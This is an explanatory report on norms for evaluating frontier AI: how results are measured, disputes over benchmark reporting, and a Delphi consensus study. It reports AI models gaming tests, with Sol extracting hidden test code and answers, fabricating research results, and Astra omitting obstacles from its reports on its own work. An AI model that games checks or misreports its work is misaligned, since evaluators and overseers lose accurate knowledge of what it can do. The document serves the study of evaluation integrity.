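# Setting shared evaluation norms for frontier AI systems before misconduct occurs

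## What are shared evaluation norms, and what counts as misconduct?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers evaluate their own models, outside organisations run further tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and under what restrictions. An evaluation norm is a shared expectation about how people design, run or report these tests, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Many of these norms are still unsettled. Evaluators who spoke to the American broadcaster NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described a field without uniform rules on how they work with the companies they assess or what their reports include.

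The most important tests are those of frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the tools and software they run with. This group changes within months. In late 2026 it included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which topped the capability index of the research organisation Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both on Epoch's own tasks, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

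Capability evaluations measure what a system can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Behaviour evaluations measure what a system tends to do when it has a choice. For example, the same model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its own work, according to OpenAI's system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a release), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Safeguard evaluations measure how well protections hold under attack. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it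 would otherwise refuse, had declined, and it adjusted what the model refuses. NPR also counts assessments of a company's safety procedures as evaluations.

### From a question to a published number

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides a capability test into its target, the task, the system under test, the inputs, the criteria for a good answer, the metric and the analysis. Each part involves choices that affect the score, and a norm could fix any of them. A June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on one choice. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examined the model before its public release and published the results in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026).

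The evaluator first has to decide which property to measure. METR wanted to know whether Sol could fully automate AI research and whether it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR focused more on capability than on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) because it judged that, for current models, limited capability does more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

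METR's measure of capability is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a statistical model predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to the AI's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

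Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance is one half.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, but people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The time horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

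Task selection therefore determines much of the result. METR's suite has over a hundred self-contained, automatically gradable tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When it enlarged the suite in January 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the work had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks in question. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because the suite has too few tasks hard enough to separate the strongest models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that by November METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's own account of that update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant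 model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

A model needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and limits. METR used one called ReAct, a fairly simple loop of reasoning and tool use. The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Sol scored 88.8 alone on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 91.9 in a mode that passes parts of the job to other agents. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0, so changing the set-up raised the score almost four times as much as changing the model.

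Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance. METR first tries a model on a small development set, where it picks a harness and fixes spurious failures, before moving to the separate tasks that count towards the result. This makes it less tempting to tune the set-up to the final tasks. For Sol, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. More effort or better access might still have produced a higher score. AISI says the same of its network test and presents its results as the minimum that the models can do.

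Results also depend partly on chance, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR normally does six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the units of text a model processes), for a total of about 1,000 runs. It previously did around eight per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A norm could set a minimum number of runs, but each extra run adds expense and time, and the whole process already takes one to two weeks.

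METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Such cheating complicated the scoring of Sol. On one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide the scores. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness, and it calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

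| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. The scoring rule also changes the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

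Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do the work as specified, but it may understate the ability of a model that took a shortcut where it could have found an honest solution. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding an exploit also takes skill. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data on several long tasks, which carry most of the information about where the curve falls. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

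METR published all three estimates and explained why it distrusted them. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet the Critical threshold, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A reader who saw only the conclusion would not know that part of the evidence came from the developer, or that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says this review did not alter its conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below that level in self-improvement.

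### Norms, standards and laws

The same expectation can be more or less binding. METR treats cheating as failure, but this is one organisation's internal rule. If evaluators generally came to expect it of one another, it would be an informal norm, and anyone who ignored it would risk little more than criticism.

A standard is a norm that a recognised body has written down precisely enough for someone to check compliance. The closest thing outside evaluators have to a standard is AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions that several of them have adopted voluntarily. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. That figure gave readers a point of comparison when SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had received four business days with OpenAI's Astra.

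The state can enforce evaluation norms that are set in law. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to test those models according to standardised protocols (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). The Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, and NPR found no law in force that mandated third-party evaluation. In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also address frontier developers. METR summarised their key provisions for lab staff in January 2026.

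Several groups write these rules, and none has authority over all of them. Labs set the capability thresholds that trigger their own safeguards and decide what their system cards include. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety claims, develop methods and negotiate the terms of access. NPR cites an estimate that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Academics build many of the benchmarks, and Dave and colleagues argue that the lasting ones define what the field regards as progress. Government institutes such as AISI run their own tests, while standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization turn settled practice into documents that others can audit against. Legislators can make any of this compulsory. Funders and the media also have influence, because high scores attract money and attention.

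### Misconduct, error, disagreement and accident

Evaluation misconduct means knowingly running, reporting or obstructing an evaluation in a way that misleads others about the system. "Cheating" in METR's sense describes what a model does during a test, and misconduct begins only when people knowingly misrepresent or hide it. A developer would commit misconduct if it saw METR's three figures, understood that cheating had produced the largest, and announced a horizon of 270 hours without mentioning the cheating. It would also be misconduct to give an evaluator a deliberately weakened model and describe it as the release version. Nothing like this happened with Sol. Buntz reported that OpenAI's system card acknowledged that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

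An honest error differs from misconduct because the evaluator does not know the reported result is wrong. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of a curve fit that restrains extreme estimates. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained in a post on its modelling assumptions. METR had believed its earlier figures, and it recorded the correction on its public results page.

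People can disagree fiercely about method without anyone having deceived anyone. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human comparison group is small and biased. He says METR is candid about the tasks but less forthcoming about the people, and this second complaint is closer to a criticism of conduct. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. For OpenAI at 80% reliability, he estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks, after his own adjustments, and says the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times that. He still calls the people at METR honest. The dispute is about how well benchmarks represent real work, and both sides have published their reasoning for others to challenge.

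Accidents are unplanned events during a test. The infrastructure that runs METR's tasks sometimes breaks, and staff have to restart the runs. Sol's extraction of hidden source code is a more serious example, because the test environment exposed an answer that METR had meant to keep from the model. Some accidents have effects outside the test. An accident of any size can lead to misconduct if someone conceals it to protect a result.

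Outsiders can rarely see what a developer or evaluator knew, and an inflated score looks the same whether it came from a lie or an overlooked bug. A scoring rule that everyone agreed to before the test makes misconduct easier to establish. If a developer had committed to counting cheating as failure, a claim of 270 hours would break that commitment regardless of intent. Someone would still have to detect the cheating, and METR's reviewers needed judgement as well as software to do that.

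## What has already gone wrong in AI evaluation?

Since late 2024, developers, benchmark makers and their critics have argued publicly over several AI test results. Few of those accused had clearly broken a written rule. They were mostly criticized for what they hadn't told their readers.

### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena, now called Arena, runs a website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from the results of paired contests. A model with a 100-point lead should beat its rival about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls the leaderboard the de facto standard for comparing generative models.

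In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. A different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation and entered as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", ranked near the top of the LMArena leaderboard. LMArena's policy was to publish results only for publicly available models. However, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, no rule specifically banned customised versions, and Meta had put "experimental" in the entry's name. Meta did not say that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

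Meta answered that it tries many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. Meta also denied artificially boosting its scores, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta had not read its policy as the site expected and should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and tested the public version. According to AINews, that version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

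Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence of intent in any of these disputes, but it may be second-hand. LeCun had recently said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The entry's label is also evidence against a plan to pass one model off as another. Meta's presentation was misleading, but the evidence does not settle whether anyone meant to deceive.

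Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, now explicitly requires a company that wants a leaderboard score shortly before a public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

### Publishing the best of many private tests

LMArena also let companies test unreleased models anonymously and see the scores privately. Singh and colleagues criticised this practice in the same month as the Llama 4 dispute, using data on about 2 million contests that covered 243 models from 42 providers. To find the anonymous entries, they crawled about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total was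 43 when they included the site's separate vision leaderboard.

If a company publishes only its best result, the score will tend to be too high even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose that every variant has a true score of 1200, and that the limited number of votes adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected value of the best measured score among N variants is then:

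E[best of N] = 1200 + 10 × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With one variant, m(1) is zero, because a single score is as likely to be too high as too low. With two, m(2) is 1/√π, or about 0.56, because the company can discard the lower score. Each further variant raises m(N) by adding another chance of a large lucky error.

| Private variants tested | Expected best score | True score |
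|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 | 1200 |
| 10 | 1215 | 1200 |
| 27 | 1220 | 1200 |
| 50 | 1222 | 1200 |

To see whether this happens on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can still benefit from the noise by keeping the better of two scores.

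How much a company gains this way is less certain. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, because extra tries never lower the expected maximum. LMArena pointed out that the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, a spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. In the formula above, that would mean noise of about 5 points instead of 10. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 52% of contests, but the lead can still move it up several places where scores are close together.

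LMArena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best models, which benefits users. This argument is fair when the variants really differ and the company releases the winner, but weaker when the winner is only better at pleasing the site's voters or when the public gets a different model, as happened with Llama 4.

Private tests also supplied companies with data, because a company that serves its own model can collect the prompts sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

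*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested how much training on Arena data helps. Raising that data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test meant to resemble the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but showed limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the experiment did not measure human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of the site's activity and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides roughly agreed on the total.

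LMArena replied to the charge of favouritism that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the critics worked. The critics had disclosed that they submitted models to the leaderboard. They said they did not learn that some companies were testing multiple variants until they asked LMArena why their own model appeared so rarely.

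Arena still allows private testing. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a provider could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena's April 2026 policy does neither. Companies can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has started. If a model went through anonymous testing before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes reduce the effect of luck shown in the worked example, but the policy does not specify how many are required.

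Arena has become more open about its methods. It keeps a public list of retired models and records changes of method in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that LMArena had quietly dropped 205 models, while its official list included only 47. But Arena's commitment to share data looks weaker. In 2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, while Arena's current policy commits it to releasing only portions of the data.

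### OpenAI's undisclosed role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test made of new, unpublished mathematics problems. The problems were kept unpublished to prevent contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

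The first four versions of Epoch's paper on FrontierMath did not acknowledge OpenAI's support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the late disclosure. According to The Decoder, the post claimed that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement.

Epoch AI gave its side in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems still in preparation, whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised,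 Fortune (2025) reported.

Scientists normally disclose who funds their work, but OpenAI and Epoch had agreed by contract to withhold that information. The omission was deliberate, but it does not show that o3's score was false. OpenAI had the solutions and only a verbal agreement with Epoch not to train on them, but the critics did not show that it had trained on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately. He added that Epoch could not vouch for the result before an independent test on the held-back problems, according to The Decoder. The evidence establishes a hidden conflict of interest but leaves open whether anyone misled the public about the model.

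Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. The promise covers only Epoch's own benchmarks. OpenAI kept ownership of the FrontierMath problems and commissioned harder ones. Developers still use FrontierMath to advertise their models. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a 98% score on the benchmark's hardest tier in its opening text.

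### Releases without a timely safety report

Outsiders had a result to question in the FrontierMath dispute, but they didn't even have a model card (Google's version of a system card) when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025. Google published one about three weeks later. In July 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had run. Google said in its defense that the March release was experimental.

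The promise had no deadline and did not settle whether an experimental version counted as a release. Google could therefore argue that it had kept its word, even though people were using the model before they could read about its safety tests. Such a delay is not evidence that a company is hiding a bad result. California's SB 53 has since set a legal deadline by requiring large developers, from January 2026, to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

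Reports that arrive on time can still leave out essential information. OpenAI reported that the hallucination rate on an internal test had fallen from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that Astra's system card had "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot work out how much of the drop could be due to chance.

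### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an AI has to work out by playing. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran models from different companies in the same simple harness to compare them fairly. OpenAI objected to this harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), because it discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long histories (compaction). Turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

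When Astra launched on 3 September, ARC Prize released results for both set-ups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's two features. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

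Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI put the 99.9% score in the opening text of its launch post. A table further down compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI said that it had run Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed to match real-world performance better, and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote did not mention that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* put the like-for-like comparison at 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledged that the site's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatch.

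OpenAI had good reason to report the adapter result, since developers can use the same features. The comparison with Sol is much harder to defend, because OpenAI itself had shown five weeks earlier that the two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. The comparison with Claude Opus 5 has a similar weakness, as a harness built by Nvidia took that model from 30.2% to clearing every level. Still, OpenAI disclosed the change of harness, and ARC Prize published the full results the same day. The dispute was about presentation, and the evidence does not show an intent to mislead.

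ARC Prize concluded that the two harnesses measure different things: the standard one compares models under equal conditions, and the adapter measures what a model can do with its maker's own features. ARC Prize now reports both results on its leaderboard, with labels. Arena also names the harness in some of its 2026 entries.

### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI revised other figures in the same launch post after publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate dropped from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. The listed FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% before rising again. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test went from 5.5% to 11.5%, a result that OpenAI traced to a reasoning level it does not sell. Some edits favoured a competitor by raising two Anthropic models' scores on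 a healthcare test.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that the figures, after fixes, were its best estimates. Researchers at Stanford were more suspicious, and described how quickly a company can rerun tests under different conditions to get a higher score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing".

The ARC-AGI-3 score changed before publication. OpenAI's advance draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's adapter score at maximum effort, but the launch post gave 99.9%, the score at high effort. OpenAI's stated rule is to report the highest score at any effort level. Choosing the best of six settings is a mild form of the selection in the Arena example, which involved 27 variants. It made little difference here because all six adapter scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%.

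Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model version, settings and grading often shift in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test, as an industry norm. In September 2026 this was still a proposal, and Forlini had needed the archived copies to find the edits.

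## What do evaluators agree on, and how was the agreement reached?

The proposal that companies should explain revised scores came from one researcher, and the literature on AI evaluation contains many similar proposals. In 2026 a project called evals-consensus ran a Delphi study to find out which ones most of the field would accept. In a Delphi study, experts rate a list of proposals, see the group's answers, and rate the list again. According to a summary by the organisers that circulated on Digg, the 121 participants agreed on 27 of 32 practices.

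### From scattered advice to 32 candidates

The list grew out of a literature review that Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) carried out as part of the EvalEval Coalition, a research collaboration, and describe in *Evaluation Cards*. They collected 748 sources from research databases, an AI search tool, citations and expert suggestions. They kept 52 papers from 2020 to 2025 and discarded most of the rest as irrelevant. Anka Reuel is also one of the two Stanford researchers who criticised the lack of detail in Astra's system card.

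Two reviewers extracted 730 items from these papers, including requirements, design advice and warnings about common failures, and sorted them by topic and purpose. Their sorting matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.865 to 0.895 on the main categories. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The reviewers' agreement on how to classify the advice does not show that following it improves an evaluation.

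Seven of the papers divided evaluations into stages or needs. The team merged these frameworks into 11 categories and, after feedback from experts, reduced them to five stages. It then worded the advice as 32 candidate practices, each with sub-items. The review's codebook describes the result as material for a Delphi study, not a finished standard.

About 44% of the 730 candidate items, which reflect the literature's priorities, concerned reporting and transparency, while only 2% concerned instrumentation, the set-up that runs and records a test. Reuel and colleagues concluded that the field attributes its weaknesses more to poor disclosure than to poor practice. But disclosure has limits, since METR published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and still had no robust measurement. The review left out the testing of AI agents, for which best practices had only begun to develop.

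### Two rounds of rating and a rule for consensus

Four stakeholder groups, including labs, auditors and government institutes, rated the candidates in two rounds. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter for researchers, reports that the organisers had preregistered the study, putting their method and rules for consensus on record in advance.

Fixing the consensus rule early matters because Delphi studies define consensus in different ways, and organisers who chose a rule after seeing the ratings could decide which items passed. In *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), which sets reporting rules for statistical studies of publications, an item passed if 80% of participants rated it 7 or higher on a nine-point scale. Studies commonly use 75%, according to the same guideline. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026),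 a Delphi study of 272 experts, required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it.

A rule can also protect individual groups. Suppose a practice passes if at least 70% of all participants and at least 50% of each group endorse it. The table shows invented votes on one practice.

| Group | Members | Endorse in round 1 | Endorse in round 2 |
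|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 50 | 45 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Auditors | 30 | 26 (87%) | 26 (87%) |
| Government institutes | 20 | 13 (65%) | 13 (65%) |
| Labs | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 (50%) |
| All participants | 120 | 92 (77%) | 94 (78%) |

The practice clears the 70% threshold in round 1 but fails the group condition because only 40% of the lab members endorse it. The participants see these results before round 2, two lab members change their minds, and the practice passes. Without the group condition, it would have passed in round 1, largely because academics are the biggest group. With an 80% threshold, it would have failed in both rounds.

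The group condition prevents a large group from imposing a practice on the people who have to carry it out. It also gives each group a veto, so in this example 11 lab members could block a practice that the other 109 participants wanted, even one meant to restrain labs.

A change of mind between rounds is hard to interpret. The two lab members might have heard a good argument, or they might only have noticed that they were in the minority. In the AI risk study, participants saw the reasons behind other people's ratings as well as charts of the numbers, so arguments could have persuaded them.

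The February digest invited readers to nominate themselves for the evals-consensus panel. Volunteers probably care more about careful evaluation than the average lab employee does, so their agreement may overstate support in the wider field.

The participants accepted 84% of the practices but only 73 of the 109 more detailed sub-items, or 67%. It is easier to agree that a report should quantify uncertainty than to agree on how. The project then published its guidance with a signed public statement, as the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported.

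### What the practices ask of evaluators

Reuel and colleagues printed the candidate list while the Delphi process was still under way. Their list has 108 sub-items, one fewer than in the organisers' summary, so the wording may have changed slightly. The table condenses all 32 candidates, including the five that failed.

| Stage | Number | What the candidates cover |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | People involved; purpose; preregistered design; property measured; threats or consequences; limits of validity; metrics; uncertainty; statistical analysis; task construction; sources of test items; research ethics |
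| Before the run | 8 | Analysis plan and externally verifiable readiness checks; correct answers; scoring rubrics and judges; judge training; data splits; piloting and baselines; contamination, gaming and evaluation awareness; reporting commitments |
| During the run | 3 | Logs and settings; changes and elicitation; failures and constraints |
| Later use | 3 | Access to outputs; versions and re-evaluation; documentation and maintenance |
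| Publication | 6 | Evidence for claims; comparisons between models; publication status and corrections; costs; release context and access limits; replication |

At the design stage, evaluators have to say which property they are measuring and what claim the result should support. Saying this clearly would help prevent misreadings, such as the common one of METR's time horizon. Evaluators also have to estimate uncertainty and justify the number of tasks and runs.

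Before the run, evaluators define a correct answer and decide how to treat refusals and unreadable outputs. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 60% if refusals count as errors and 75% if the evaluator excludes them. If an AI model grades the answers, the evaluator has to name the model, disclose its instructions and test its judgements against independent checks.

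During the run, evaluators record the settings they actually used, the model and tool versions, any failures or retries, and any departures from the plan. These records let an outsider distinguish a planned change from one made after seeing a disappointing score.

Some of the sub-items would have applied to earlier disputes. Evaluators have to say whether they tested a different version from the one released, which Meta did not make clear with Llama 4. They also have to disclose any earlier versions they tested without reporting the results, a practice that was possible on LMArena. Evaluators who compare models have to explain how they standardised prompts, scoring and access, which would have exposed the mismatch in OpenAI's table of ARC-AGI-3 scores. These rules only require disclosure, so a company could follow them and still choose a test that favours its own model.

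### What preregistration can prevent

Evaluators preregister by recording a plan, with a date others can check, before they see the results. Under the candidate norms, they would do this before developers build a test and again before the developers run it. Evaluators would also commit in advance to the comparisons and uncertainty estimates they will report.

AI experiments especially need such a record because repeating them is cheap. A researcher can try many prompts, and readers may see only the last. Suppose that a researcher tests 15 prompts, that none has a real effect, and that each has an independent 5% chance of producing a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is:

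1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 0.54

Results from similar prompts are usually related, so the real chance of at least one false positive would normally be lower than 54%, but it would still exceed 5%. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) addresses this problem with a template in which researchers report how many prompts they explored, which models they tried, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. The paper does not treat 15 attempts as misconduct, since developing a prompt is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment.

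The template also requires researchers to decide in advance how to handle refusals, such as by excluding or retrying them. That decision could have produced either of the two scores in the example above. Preregistration does not make the chosen rule correct, however, because an evaluator can commit to a poor measure of the wrong property and still follow the plan perfectly.

### Why piloting and outside checks divided the groups

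Labs, auditors and government institutes disagreed about two of the candidate norms. One was that evaluators should pilot the test and calibrate baselines. The other was that they should have an analysis plan and do pre-run checks that outsiders could verify.

A pilot is a small trial on a few selected systems. It can reveal broken scoring, tasks that are too easy, and shortcuts that a model might exploit. METR's trial runs on its development set serve a similar purpose. A pilot might have exposed the hidden source code that Sol extracted, although a weaker model used in the pilot might not have found it.

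The two practices would create different problems for each group, which may explain the split. An auditor with only four business days, as SecureBio had with Astra, might have to choose between a pilot and a larger final test. A lab may still be changing the model and its settings shortly before launch, and a public plan could reveal an unreleased product. A government institute may have more time, as AISI did for its simulated network, but it may have to keep tests of dangerous capabilities secret. Auditors also have a reason to want a fixed plan, because they could use it to resist a client who wanted a more favorable analysis.

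The objection about time is weaker if a pilot prevents a wasted test. UK AISI reported that France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends that evaluators with limited resources start with lightweight tests to see whether deeper work is worthwhile. A very short deadline could still leave no time to act on the pilot's results.

The candidate list mentions cryptographic hashes, which partly address the objection about secrecy. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. A lab could publish the hash of its plan before a test and the plan itself afterwards. Anyone could then recalculate the hash to confirm that the plan had not changed.

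A lab could exploit this method by publishing hashes of several plans and later revealing only the one that suited the result. Whoever runs the registry would have to track every plan and ask what happened to the missing ones. A hash also would not prove that anyone had checked the scoring code. For that, an outsider would need to see the code or trust someone who had.

The wording of the candidates may also have contributed to the disagreement. The second candidate combined an analysis plan with readiness checks and outside verification, so a participant who wanted the plan but opposed outside verification had to give all three a single rating. The failed vote therefore does not show that the groups rejected planning. Separate ratings of the sub-items can reveal such differences if the organisers report them by group.

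### What governments have agreed on

Governments have been working on a narrower set of practices. In November 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network has refocused on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It has ten members, including Australia and Canada.

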